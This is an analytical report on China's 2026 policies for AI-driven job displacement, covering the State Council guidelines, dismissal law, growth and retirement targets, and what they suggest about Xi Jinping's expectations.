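In June the State Council issued its five-year plan for the employment-first strategy. Its aims include stable employment, a fairer job market and better matching of people to jobs (Zou, 2026, *China to streamline its employment structure*). In the plan's opening section, the council makes avoiding large-scale unemployment a "bottom line" and promises that at least one person will find work in every household where nobody has a job. The council also wants to keep employment steady in labour-intensive industries, as Huang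 reports in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*. According to Global Times (2026), whose summary mentions AI only as a source of work, the council wants local governments to back start-ups that apply AI, explore forms of work in which people and AI collaborate, and strengthen AI's role in creating jobs.

### The October 2026 guidelines

On 23 October, the State Council's General Office published the guidelines that the labour ministry had promised in January. The office ranks above the ministry and issues instructions on the cabinet's behalf. It addressed the guidelines to every province and ministry as *yijian*, or "opinions". Officials have to act on opinions, but they are not a law that a worker could use to sue an employer.

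The General Office groups its 18 tasks into six areas, starting with job creation. It wants the richer eastern provinces to build up the core AI industry, and central and western provinces to take on related work such as labelling data and making smart devices. Qualifying AI firms can apply for special loans for businesses that keep or add staff. The office also wants officials to publish standards for new occupations, including "AI trainer" and "digital manager", so that people can earn recognised qualifications in them.

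The second area is how firms adopt AI, where the General Office comes closest to restraining them. It wants AI used first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, it wants officials to be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of adoption and to minimise the shock to workers. It also encourages firms to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers before a large-scale rollout and help them move to other work. The office doesn't say how long the period should last or whether workers would stay on full pay.

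Some press reports make these measures sound stricter than they are. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*, the government requires firms to explore a buffer period, but the verb in the Chinese text of the measures is *guli*, "encourage". Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, opens by saying that China is asking companies to assess AI's effect on employment, but those assessments are mainly the authorities' job.

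When officials review an AI project that could severely harm employment, they must assess that risk if the state controls who may enter the market. A citywide robotaxi service, which needs permits, would probably require such an assessment. The departments concerned then have to arrange help for workers who must change jobs, but the General Office doesn't tell them to reject or shrink the project. For all other AI projects, officials assess the risk "in light of actual conditions", which leaves much to their judgement.

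The next two areas are training and employment services. The General Office wants universities to open AI courses unusually fast and local governments to draw graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed into AI training. It also wants employment offices to use AI to match people with vacancies and find those who qualify for help. Eligible displaced workers should get career advice, training and job recommendations. Those with unemployment insurance should receive their benefits in full and on time.

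The fifth area is workers' rights, social security and income distribution. The office tells officials to act against hiring discrimination, fake job advertisements and invasions of privacy caused by the misuse of algorithms. It encourages delivery riders and other flexible workers to join the pension scheme for urban employees, and wants to extend the injury insurance trials Xi mentioned in 2024.

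The task under the heading on income distribution is narrower than the heading suggests. The office asks firms to design suitable pay for AI staff, reward highly qualified people for their knowledge and follow reference minimum wages for skilled workers. It also encourages them to invest more in open-source and public-interest AI, so that workers can do more and earn more. These measures would help people whose skills remain in demand, but they would not transfer income from the owners of the software to the people it replaces.

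In the last area, ministries share data on AI and employment, build models to spot trouble in particular regions and industries, and survey which jobs AI is creating or eliminating. They also have to add AI to the government's existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment and prepare response plans.

The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, addressed the subject again on 3 November in a statement that created no new duties. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised to monitor displacement more closely and make the social security system better suited to new ways of working, according to the business news site Yicai. 联合早报's *中国国家发改委：密切关注AI对就业影响* reports that Wang also wanted "model trainer" and "data labeller" added to the national list of occupations.

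Wang also said that AI Plus would focus first on work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult, and gave mining, work at height and disaster relief as examples. Much office work is also tedious, so officials could apply these priorities to many more people than Wang's examples suggest.

### When an employer may dismiss someone

Workers' strongest protection comes from the Labour Contract Law of 2008. Under Article 40, an employer can dismiss someone with 30 days' notice if the "objective circumstances" behind the contract have changed so much that it can no longer be carried out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Some employers have argued that the arrival of AI is such a change.

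An arbitration panel in Beijing ruled against a company that had automated a worker's job of collecting map data by hand and closed the department. The panel held that the company had chosen to adopt AI for business reasons, so it couldn't treat the consequences as an outside event and pass the risk to its staff. The city's labour authorities published the case in December 2025. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in a case publicised in spring 2026, in which the company had offered an employee another post at much lower pay and dismissed him when he refused it.

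Neither decision bans a firm from replacing people with AI, but replacement alone doesn't justify a dismissal. The firm has to negotiate, offer reasonable alternative work or pay compensation. Chinese tribunals don't have to follow earlier rulings as English or American courts do, although labour authorities publish model cases so that other panels will take note of them.

The law is also more permissive when a firm dismisses many people at once, so a large employer may find it legally easier to dismiss 400 people because of AI than to dismiss one. Article 41 covers cuts of at least 20 people, or a tenth of the workforce, and lists "major technological innovation" among the permitted grounds if the firm has first tried changing people's contracts. The firm must also explain the cuts to the union or to all staff 30 days ahead and report its plan to the labour authorities.

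### What the rules mean for a call centre

Suppose an online retailer employs 500 people in its own call centre and buys software that can handle all but the hardest calls, which still require 100 staff. The retailer doesn't need official permission to install it.

| Stage | What someone must do | What the government encourages | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the software | Nothing specific, because no official review takes place | Using AI first where work is dangerous or staff are scarce | Whether local officials assess the project anyway |
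| Setting the pace | Officials: show caution in labour-intensive industries | People and AI working together | Whether a call centre counts, and how slow is slow enough |
| Telling the staff | Firm: give 30 days' notice of mass redundancies | Earlier warning and a buffer period | The length of the period and the pay during it |
| Cutting posts | Firm: show legal grounds, try new terms, pay severance | Moving people to other work | Whether the firm replaces people who leave |
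| Afterwards | Officials: pay benefits to insured workers and help them look for work | Training in AI, starting a business | What people live on when the benefits end |

Local officials could still pressure the retailer. They might delay a subsidy or ask it to spread the cuts over two years, and a firm that depends on their goodwill would probably agree. How well the guidelines protect the staff therefore depends heavily on whether the city's leaders worry more about unemployment or about falling behind in AI.

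Severance pay isn't high enough to stop the retailer from dismissing people. It is normally one month's wages for each year of service, and double that if the dismissal was unlawful and the worker doesn't return to the job. An agent who has earned 6,000 yuan a month for five years would get 30,000 yuan, or 60,000 at the double rate. If the software saved the retailer 5,000 yuan a month per agent replaced, the savings would cover even the larger sum in a year.

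The retailer could also avoid dismissing anyone. If a third of the agents quit each year and it hired no replacements, the centre would shrink from 500 people to about 100 in four years. Nobody would be entitled to notice, severance or a buffer period. The cuts would instead hurt people who would have applied for those jobs, many of them young. A graduate who has never had a job can't claim unemployment insurance.

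This is a serious gap, because firms can adopt AI gradually and many will prefer to avoid a dispute. The surveys and monitoring that the General Office wants might reveal the missing vacancies, but officials would have few ways to respond beyond general subsidies for hiring and training.

### How much job loss the measures could absorb

The government hasn't published a forecast of how many jobs AI will eliminate, so its remedies are the best guide to what it expects. Retraining is among the most important, and China subsidised over 11 million training places in 2025. If AI displaced 1 per cent of the country's roughly 470 million urban workers in a year, 4.7 million people would need help, and the training system could probably cope. If AI displaced 5 per cent, more than 23 million people would need places, enough to fill the whole programme for over two years even if nobody else received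 any training.

The government also relies heavily on new occupations. Qiu Chaoyi, in a commentary published on Huanqiu after the January briefing, notes that China recognised more than 70 of them in the five years to 2025. Qiu accepts that AI may take over standardised and entry-level jobs, but argues that machines have always ended up creating more work than they destroyed. An officially recognised occupation may employ very few people, however. The core AI industry is still too small to absorb many displaced clerks by itself, and software may soon do much of the data labelling. Most of the replacement jobs would have to come from services and other industries, where the General Office hopes AI will stimulate new demand.

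Some economists think the government is trying to slow job losses to give workers time to adjust. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao that new technology usually displaces workers before new industries are ready to employ them. Since nobody can predict what those industries will be, Chen thought the most useful step now was to slow the displacement. Zhang Jie of Renmin University told Beijing Daily that the guidelines are meant to prevent a huge short-term shock. If change is gradual, Zhang said, workers can move to other industries and learn new skills. The economist Cai Fang is less confident, and warns that the new jobs may be fewer than those lost, as well as arriving later.

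Retraining, job-matching and slower adoption in exposed trades are what a government would choose if it expected a disruptive shock that the economy could absorb. If officials saw AI simply as a productivity tool, they would have little reason to plan for a buffer period or to slow adoption in labour-intensive industries. They have also included AI in the system for preventing large-scale unemployment, which suggests that they take a worse outcome seriously too. But governments prepare for many things they consider unlikely, and the General Office gives no figure for what would count as large-scale.

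None of the measures provides for permanently lower demand for labour. Unemployment benefit lasts two years at most, even for people who have paid in for a decade or longer. Pension contributions still come mainly from wages and other earnings. Bringing flexible workers into the urban scheme protects them in old age, but the scheme would still lose contributions if paid work declined. The General Office also does not propose a basic income, a tax on automation or a large expansion of public jobs.

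It also leaves out shorter working hours, which Chinese scholars had suggested three months earlier. Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, add AI's ability to teach itself to a standard economic model of automation, in which machines and people compete for tasks. They find that this ability may make unemployment and income inequality worse than the model otherwise predicts, and they recommend that the state gradually shorten the statutory working week.

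For example, if ten people at a firm each work 40 hours a week, AI might reduce the work needed from 400 hours to 320. The firm could keep eight people on 40 hours or all ten on 32. Shorter hours would save two jobs, but either weekly pay would fall or the firm would pay more per hour. A government that expected demand for labour to keep falling would have good reason to consider shorter hours, because it could cut them again as machines improved.

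A future government could cite two vague phrases to justify a more permanent policy of paying everyone a share of the gains from AI. The General Office asks officials to make good use of the "dividends" of AI to protect employment and improve people's lives, and Wang Ruomeng promised social security that is *puhui*, a word that can mean universal or just widely available. Neither phrase comes with a budget or a source of money yet, and the first appears in a task about insurance for flexible workers. The General Office has also asked for research on how AI will affect employment and income distribution in the longer term. Officials apparently regard those effects as an open question, and they haven't yet prepared for the most radical ones.

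### How far the measures are Xi's

The five-year plan recommendations of October 2025 are the most closely tied to Xi, because he led the drafting and heads the committee that adopted them. The joint guidelines of September 2024 come next, since they carry the Central Committee's name and follow his speech on employment. AI Plus and the June 2026 plan are State Council documents, so they are primarily the work of Li Qiang's government. The October 2026 guidelines are less closely tied to Xi than those, because the State Council's General Office issued them with the Council's consent, according to the full text, and the Party's General Office did not co-sign them. Wang Ruomeng's remarks in November are those of a departmental official.

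The documents closest to Xi contain the least about AI and jobs. He shares responsibility for a general instruction to deal with technology's effects on employment, but the buffer period, the caution in labour-intensive industries and the plans for handling mass unemployment come from the cabinet's side. This partly follows the usual sequence that Ang describes. These details may reflect what Xi wants, or only what labour officials think his instruction requires.

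The title of the October guidelines connects them more closely with Xi. It refers to an "employment-friendly mode of development", a phrase from the employment programme that he set out in May 2024 and that the joint guidelines turned into policy. The labour ministry used the phrase at its January briefing, and the State Council repeated it in June. By Wang's standard for Party formulas, a phrase that so many offices use is a real commitment. But it originally meant that economic policy in general should create jobs, and the State Council later applied it to AI.

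The guidelines' last instruction requires officials to report major matters to the Central Committee as well as the State Council, so if AI caused heavy job losses somewhere, Xi would probably hear of it through these reports. That is more useful evidence than the fact that the guidelines name Xi Jinping Thought as their guiding ideology, which is routine in documents of this kind.

The cabinet would be very unlikely to publish 18 tasks on such a sensitive subject if Xi objected. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad's summary of a *China Daily* report, Peking University economist Zhang Dandan sees them as an important change, from letting technology advance first and leaving the labour market to adapt, to coordinating the two from the start. A change that large would normally need the top leadership's agreement. The guidelines are therefore fairly good evidence that Xi accepts a policy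 of slowing and cushioning displacement. They are much weaker evidence of how many jobs he expects AI to eliminate, because he could have approved them as a precaution.

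## Do China's growth, retirement and AI targets assume a transformed economy?

China's official targets through 2035 assume growth close to the recent rate and a shrinking supply of workers. None of them requires AI to transform the economy. China's AI adoption targets sound more dramatic, but the government hasn't said what they measure.

### The growth targets and Xi's part in them

The government is aiming for growth of 4.5 to 5 per cent in 2026, after 5 per cent in 2025. The national legislature approved Premier Li Qiang's report containing the target on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *China releases full text of government work report* (2026). In the part of the report reprinted as the State Council's *Main Objectives and Major Tasks for the 15th Five-Year Plan Period*, the government promises to strive for better than the target. It says it wants to leave room for reform and for dealing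 with risks. It also says the target broadly matches the economy's long-term growth potential, which means the target is partly a forecast.

The 15th Five-Year Plan gives no figure for growth. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, EUCLERA's English translation, says growth should stay "within a reasonable range" and officials will set a target each year. The plan does have a specific goal for 2035, when output per person should be double its 2020 level and match that of a moderately developed country.

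*What's Driving China's 15th Five-Year Plan?* (Kruger, 2025) takes this to mean an income of $20,000 per person after inflation, and calculates that the economy must grow by an average of 4.17 per cent a year from 2026 to 2035. Caixin Global (2025) reports the same rate as a minimum, citing official guidance, and calls it ambitious because demand is weak and new sources of growth are hard to develop.

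Xi is more closely tied to the 2035 income goal than to the annual target. In *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee*, Xi (2025) told the committee that he had headed the group drafting its proposals for the plan. He said the income goal "dictates that we must maintain an appropriate rate" of development. He also endorsed steady gains in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. He gave no percentages because he wanted the objectives to be mainly qualitative, and he left the numbers to the later outline. The 4.17 per cent follows from the income goal he committed himself to.

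Xi doesn't mention AI in the explanation. He calls modernisation a gradual process that takes the hard work of "one generation after another", which is standard Party language. He also warns of mounting downward pressure on the economy. This warning is more informative, because he was explaining why the plan needed to raise consumer spending, and he evidently expected weak demand to remain a problem for several years.

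### Ordinary growth and explosive growth

Writers often use 30 per cent a year as the rate for "explosive growth" from AI. The table compares this with the official rates and with 10 per cent, roughly China's growth rate in its fastest decades. The last column shows when output would reach the level Kruger calculates for 2035 if growth at each rate had begun in January 2026.

| Annual growth | Time to double | Output after nine years | 2035 level reached |
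|---|---|---|---|
| 4.17% | 17 years | 1.4 times as large | End of 2035 |
| 4.5% | 16 years | 1.5 times | Spring 2035 |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.4 times | Spring 2030 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 10.6 times | Summer 2027 |

If output grew by 30 per cent a year, China would meet its 2035 goal in about a year and a half. Even if output grew by 4.5 per cent a year until the end of 2030 and by 30 per cent only after that, it would reach the 2035 level before the end of 2031. The official goal therefore makes sense as a central forecast only if explosive growth comes after 2035 or not at all.

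Local and industrial targets are similarly modest. Shanghai is one of the country's main centres for AI start-ups, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils socio-economic development targets for 2026-30* (2026) sets a target of around 5 per cent growth a year to 2030. Under the national outline, the core digital industries are to rise from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. If the whole economy grows by 4.5 per cent a year, those industries need to grow by about 7.6 per cent a year. That is healthy growth for a favoured sector, but the target leaves out most of what AI might do for the hospitals, farms and factories that use it.

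### How much productivity a shrinking workforce needs

Kruger expects the working-age population to fall by an average of 0.8 per cent a year over the decade. A growth-accounting example shows how much extra productivity would make up for this. It assumes that capital and labour each receive half of all income, that the stock of capital grows by 5 per cent a year and that employment falls as fast as the working-age population. The first two assumptions are only illustrative. The 2035 goal then requires

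TFP growth = 4.17 − (0.5 × 5) − (0.5 × −0.8) = 4.17 − 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.07 per cent a year.

With a stable workforce, China would need TFP growth of 1.67 per cent a year. The decline in workers therefore adds 0.4 percentage points to the required rate, which amounts to about 4 per cent of output after ten years. If later retirement halved that decline, the required rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points.

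| Case | Capital's share of income | Output growth | Capital growth | Change in workforce | TFP growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 goal | 0.5 | 4.17% | 5% | −0.8% | 2.1% |
| Same, stable workforce | 0.5 | 4.17% | 5% | 0 | 1.7% |
| Same, slower investment | 0.5 | 4.17% | 3% | −0.8% | 3.1% |
| Explosive growth | 0.5 | 30% | 30% | −0.8% | 15.4% |
| Explosive growth, machines do most work | 0.9 | 30% | 30% | −0.8% | 3.1% |

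AI would have to make only a modest contribution to offset the shrinking workforce. A slowdown in investment would be a bigger problem, since cutting capital growth from 5 to 3 per cent raises the TFP growth required by one percentage point. Kruger estimates a larger loss from ageing, calculating that output in 2035 would be about a tenth higher if the working-age population had stayed at its 2022 peak. But Kruger assumes that output falls in proportion to the number of workers lost, and calls the result a maximum.

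The last row shows why Xi's call for "steady" TFP gains is weak evidence against a transformed economy. If machines did most of the work, growth would come largely from building more machines, which economists count as capital. TFP could grow about as fast as in an ordinary economy with slower investment. Output growth is a better test, because a tenfold rise would be obvious however economists divided it between TFP and other sources.

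The plan's productivity target is for output per worker to grow faster than GDP, the same target that China Briefing lists for the previous plan. The target is not demanding, because output per worker automatically grows faster than GDP when the number of workers falls. In 2025, output per worker rose by 6.1 per cent, faster than GDP, but the figures imply that employment fell by about 1 per cent, which accounts for the whole gap between the two rates.

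The target also has no upper limit, so it could be met even if AI replaced workers rapidly. If output per worker rose by 10 per cent a year and GDP by 4.5 per cent, employers would need 5 per cent fewer people each year. Retirement would absorb only a small part of the fall, so urban unemployment would soon exceed the 5.5 per cent limit set in the same outline. Together, the growth and unemployment targets therefore show that the government is not planning for AI to displace workers rapidly.

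In his explanation, Xi also made it a condition of growth that personal incomes rise in step with the economy and that pay rise in step with labour productivity. If AI replaced most labour, productivity could soar while wages fell, so this condition fits best with an economy where most people still earn their living from work. He may also have included it because he fears that wages will fall behind, and the Party has many reasons to promise higher pay.

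### Later retirement

In September 2024 the legislature's standing committee voted to raise the retirement age for the first time since the 1950s. Over 15 years from 2025, it will rise from 60 to 63 for men, from 55 to 58 for women in white-collar jobs and from 50 to 55 for women in blue-collar jobs, according to Xinhua's *China to gradually raise retirement age* (2024). The minimum contribution period for a monthly pension will also rise from 15 years to 20, increasing by six months a year from 2030.

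JURIST's *China approves retirement age increase amid demographic challenges* (2024) describes the increase as a response to a shrinking workforce and an ageing population. Later retirement gives employers more workers, and it also saves the pension system money because people contribute for longer and collect for fewer years. A government that expected plenty of workers might still have raised the retirement age for the pension savings.

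However, much of the saving disappears if older people can't find work, because a 61-year-old man without a job or a pension needs support from the state or his family. Those who stay in work may hold jobs that graduates could fill, and youth unemployment was already high when the standing committee took the decision. The committee accepted more competition for jobs in the short run in return for more workers and contributions later, which suggests that the government expects the shortage of workers to outlast the shortage of jobs.

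The contribution rule also suggests that the government expects paid work to remain widely available. A woman who starts work in 2030 and contributes without a break will reach the 20-year minimum around 2050. If paid work became scarce before then, many people would fall short, and the state would have to pay their contributions, change the rule or leave them without a monthly pension. A government that expected such a shortage would have had good reason to avoid a longer minimum.

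Xi himself called for a gradual rise in the retirement age in his May 2023 speech on population, and the Party leadership included it in a reform programme in July 2024, according to Caixin Global (2024). The decision was sensitive, and Beijing Review (2024) reports that the news topped the trending list on the social media site Weibo and set off a widespread debate. A leader confident that machines would soon make up for the shrinking workforce could have postponed the rise again.

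### More births

The five-year plan also promises childcare subsidies, tax deductions for parents and more nursery places. It aims to essentially eliminate out-of-pocket charges for hospital births covered by the policy, and to look into adjusting the subsidies over time. The stated purpose is to reduce the cost of having and raising children and stabilise the number of births.

Measures to support births can't supply employers with workers for about two decades. A child born in 2027 will be 22 in 2049, and her parents may work less in the meantime to look after her. Anyone who supports births for economic reasons must therefore expect China to need more workers in mid-century, long after most of today's AI plans expire.

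But Xi could want more children for other reasons. They will become consumers, taxpayers, soldiers and carers for their parents, and a country whose population shrinks quickly may lose influence abroad. Some of these reasons would remain if machines did most of the work. Later retirement, which directly adds workers within a few years, is therefore stronger evidence than support for births that he expects a shortage of workers.

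*Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), which Xi's group drafted, describes China's changing population structure as a new challenge for economic development and, in the same passage, says that employment is under considerable pressure. So the leadership sees a shortage of suitable jobs now and a shortage of people in the longer term. AI could ease the shortage of people while worsening the shortage of jobs.

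Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* interprets the government's AI programme mainly as a response to ageing. It cites forecasts that the share of people over 60 will rise from about 22 per cent to 32.5 per cent by 2035. It also quotes the state planning agency's claim that AI Plus can "reshape the path" to higher total factor productivity. On this reading, the leadership wants AI to keep growth going as the workforce shrinks. Raising the retirement age then serves the same purpose, so the government apparently doesn't expect AI to be enough by itself.

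### What 70 and 90 per cent measure

In the AI Plus directive of August 2025, the State Council set the targets that foreign commentators cite most often. The *pujilü*, a measure of how widespread something is, should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 for "new-generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. CSET's translation uses "penetration rate" for the 2027 target and "adoption rate" for the 2030 target, but the Chinese term is the same in both. The directive doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to people, firms, devices or economic activity.

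Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, takes the 2030 target to mean AI use across 90 per cent of large parts of the economy. Geopolitechs translates the 2027 figure as a "usage rate". Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, asked several people what the targets meant, including Chinese people with a background in law or policy. Their answers differed, and most said the text was unclear. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan concludes that such targets are "more gestural than actual". The United States Studies Centre also found no guidance on how officials will measure penetration.

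Whether the targets are ambitious depends on what is measured. China Electronics News (2025) gives connected cars, AI phones and smart-home equipment as examples of the devices. If owning an AI phone counts, the government could reach 70 per cent largely through people replacing their old phones. If using generative AI counts instead, 602 million people in China, or 42.8 per cent of the population, had done so in the six months to December 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. That share had risen by 25.2 percentage points in a year. It would need to rise another 27 points in two years to reach the 2027 target, which is little more than half the 2025 pace.

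If the target means that 70 per cent of firms have rebuilt their work around AI, it is far harder to meet. Sheehan called the targets "borderline impossible", and Singer doubted that China could meet them because investment in AI start-ups had fallen sharply. Singer pointed out that a hospital has to spend months or years fitting AI to its medical procedures, regulations and existing systems. Both wrote within weeks of the directive, and AI agents have since become much more capable, but some of that work would still have to be done.

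Even the strictest reading of the AI targets wouldn't show how many people the government expects to keep their jobs, since an accounting firm that uses AI agents counts the same whether it keeps all its accountants or only half.

The directive's wording is grander than its economic goals. The State Council wants AI to "reshape humanity's paradigms of production and living" and bring a revolutionary leap in productive forces. But it wants the smart economy to be a major source of growth by 2030 and, by 2035, to strongly support basic modernisation, the same goal that the 4.17 per cent growth rate is meant to meet. So the government's most ambitious AI programme is supposed to help China reach an ordinary growth target, and the State Council doesn't suggest in the directive that this target is now too low.

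Xi doesn't repeat the AI Plus numbers in his explanation of the five-year plan, so they are less clearly his than the 2035 goal.

### What a cautious planner would do

A growth target works largely as a minimum, because officials look incompetent if they miss it but face no complaints if they exceed it. High targets also encourage local governments to borrow for the kind of rushed projects that Xi warns against again in his explanation. He would therefore have reason to prefer a low target even if he were optimistic about AI.

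Suppose a planner sees a one-in-five chance that AI will raise growth to 30 per cent a year, and otherwise expects 4.5 per cent. His average forecast is

(0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 4.5) = 9.6 per cent.

A leader who gave explosive growth a 20 per cent chance would be foolish to announce a target of 9.6 per cent, because he would expect to miss it four times out of five. He would announce about 4.5 per cent, the same target as a leader who thought explosive growth was impossible. The official targets are therefore good evidence that Xi isn't counting on a transformation by 2035, but we can't tell from them whether he gives it a probability of zero or 20 per cent.

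The age of the policies weakens the evidence further. Xi traces the goal of basic modernisation by 2035 to the Party Congress of October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. According to Caixin, officials first proposed raising the retirement age in 2013 and deliberated for more than a decade. Officials can't have designed either policy around the AI systems of 2026. The leadership already knew about large language models when it went ahead with later retirement in 2024 and kept the 2035 goal in 2025. But ministries had prepared for years by then, and continuing these policies took less conviction than starting them would have.

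A planner who took transformation seriously might also keep these policies as insurance. If he raises the retirement age and AI then makes workers plentiful, the state can lower it again, though some people will have worked longer than necessary or waited longer for their pensions. If he leaves it unchanged and AI has less effect than expected, employers will be short of staff, the pension system will be short of money, and he will have lost years in which he could have phased in the change. Because the second mistake would do more harm, raising the age can be sensible even if he thinks transformation is more likely than not.

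Because the five-year plan contains no growth figure, the government can wait to see whether AI speeds up the economy and, if it does, raise the annual target each March without admitting that the plan was wrong. The 2035 income goal is a minimum, which faster growth would meet early. Pensions would be harder to adapt, because they depend on wages. The plan promises a more sustainable social security system, but the government has not announced a switch to financing pensions mainly from the profits of automated firms.

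## Why does Xi say so little about job loss from AI?

Xi may say little about job loss because he expects AI to destroy few jobs permanently. He may expect heavy losses but keep quiet to avoid frightening the public or making officials slow down adoption. He may consider the subject a matter for the labour ministry and the cabinet. Or he may have no settled view because nobody has given him a convincing forecast. These explanations can overlap. If he is unsure, for example, he has more reason to leave the details to ministries.

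| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| He expects little lasting loss | Xi promises that AI will create jobs | He makes no such promise in his main speeches on AI, and the cabinet is preparing for large-scale unemployment |
| He is worried but reticent | Xi avoids the subject while lower-ranking officials prepare | State media discuss job losses fairly openly |
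| He leaves it to ministries | Xi is equally brief about other work that ministries do | He often talks about AI safety, and goes into detail on unpaid wages |
| He has no settled view | Vague wording, requests for research, policies that change with the evidence | He has known about the question since 2018 |

### What he could have heard

Xi is aware of the question, because he named employment among AI's "new issues" in his 2018 letter to the Shanghai conference. He may still have lacked a forecast of how many jobs are at risk, and Chinese officials heard little about that at the time. That autumn, the computer scientist Tan told the legislature's Standing Committee in a lecture that general AI was still in its starting phase, and called it a misconception that machines were about to surpass people (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*).

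Tan quoted the lines in Xi's letter about public services and city management but left out the one about employment. Tan warned mostly about loss of control, legal and ethical problems, invasions of privacy and speculative bubbles. Employment came up near the end, as one of several subjects for research. Tan even listed the growth of an "unmanned economy" among AI's benefits, and expected an "intelligence dividend" to make up for China's shrinking supply of workers. Xi doesn't sit on the legislature's Standing Committee, so the lecture shows only what a senior scientist thought national legislators should know.

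By 2024 Cai had published a much darker forecast. Cai is a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research institute. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he called AI a "terminator" that could replace almost every profession, and expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) before long. He argued that no country or company will slow down because they see the AI race as a matter of survival, and that the obvious way to recover the high cost of building and running the models is to sell them as a replacement for labour. He concluded that large job losses were "nearly inevitable".

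Cai also doubted that new jobs would help the people who lost the old ones, since the new jobs usually go to others, often of a later generation. He wanted China to build a universal welfare state quickly. He argued that when jobs are disappearing fast, officials can no longer tell who is idle by choice. This contradicts Xi's position on welfare, which assumes that they can.

In a more academic article, *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, Cai (2025) explained why the losses might last. In standard theory, firms look for ways to use less of whatever is scarce and expensive. China's population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2013, and average real wages rose by 128 per cent between 2006 and 2021, against 57 per cent worldwide. Factories therefore bought robots, and by 2023 China had 1.76 million of them, 41 per cent of the world total. Up to this point automation was filling gaps in the workforce, but Cai worries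 that AI makes replacing people so cheap that firms will keep doing it after the shortage of workers has ended.

If Cai is right, a shrinking workforce offers much less protection than Chinese planners hope. But he now treated the outcome as a risk that good policy could avoid, rather than as "nearly inevitable". He wanted the government to side with workers instead of staying neutral, and to require that people make the final decision on mass layoffs. He also wanted society to pay for useful work that machines can't make much more productive, even at wages above the market rate. Cai may have changed his mind, or he may have written more carefully for a journal.

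Cai opened the 2025 article by quoting Xi's speech on AI and then his speech on employment, and called them the fundamental guide to how AI affects jobs. Xi had not connected the two subjects in either speech, but an economist could evidently do so without getting into trouble.

Similar warnings appeared closer to the Party leadership. On 14 November 2025, Study Times published an article by Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under the state planning agency. The summary in Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* quotes Gong as calling the effect on employment "real and substantial", but those words do not appear in the translation that follows. In the translation, Gong writes that AI both replaces and creates jobs, and that replacement has begun in some places and is spreading from low-skilled to more skilled occupations.

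Gong also cites a World Economic Forum projection that technology and wider economic changes will create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030, while up to 92 million disappear. An official who trusted those figures would expect a net gain of at least 78 million jobs. But Gong describes China's systems for monitoring job losses and giving early warning as weak. Eleven months later, the State Council's General Office ordered ministries to build such systems. Gong may have influenced that order, but the Central Committee had already called for early warning in October 2025, and he cites that instruction in his first sentence.

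None of this proves what Xi has read. The most direct sign that a warning reached senior leaders is the Wall Street Journal's report that large employers left a vice-premier "shaken" in 2025. Xi himself heard about AI that year from Zheng Nanning, who lectured at the April study session. In DigiChina's forum, Helen Toner described Zheng as an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, outside the areas of AI that were booming. An engineer with that background could explain computer vision, but would be a less obvious source on how AI will affect jobs such as accounting.

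### What a million job adverts can show

The best-known Chinese evidence on displacement comes from a Peking University study of job adverts on the recruitment site Zhaopin. Zhang Dandan and five colleagues published it in July 2025 in *Management World*, a leading Chinese journal. Peking University and Zhaopin (2025) later released a refined version of the method, which starts with an American database that divides occupations into 19,265 tasks. A language model scores each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time an average worker needs to do it, without lowering the quality. The researchers then match the duties in each Chinese advert to tasks in the database and average the scores for each occupation. They sampled about 200,000 adverts a year from 2018 to 2024, or 1.4 million in total.

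The result is an index of "exposure". *Large language models affecting jobs* (Li, 2025), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that editing and translation scored 0.89 in 2024, up from 0.80 two years earlier. Human resources, administration, finance and law together scored 0.68, up from 0.64. The scores don't measure the share of jobs lost, since a translator in a highly exposed job who works twice as fast may lose that job or take on twice as many clients. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?* (Zhang, 2025) lists cleaners, porters, restaurant chefs and dishwashers among the least exposed.

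The researchers found that recruitment fell more in the exposed occupations. Figures for mainland China from PwC (2026), a consultancy with a commercial interest in AI, give a rough idea of the size of the gap. In the least exposed quarter of occupations, employers posted 1.16 job adverts in 2025 for every one in 2018. In the most exposed quarter they posted 0.53, a drop of almost half. But nearly five of those years came before ChatGPT's release, so AI chatbots can't have caused the whole difference.

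The Peking University data have other weaknesses. Zhaopin's adverts come mostly from cities and are aimed at younger, better educated and better paid people, so they are a poor guide to jobs in building or farming. The site changed how it classifies occupations in 2023, just as chatbots were spreading, and the researchers warn that this could make some scores jump. Because the sample is the same size each year, it can show that accountants' share of adverts is falling, but can't by itself show how far total hiring fell. The scoring instructions also assume a model that can take in only 2,000 words at a time and can't look up recent facts. Current AI agents can do far more, so the index probably understates what AI could now take over.

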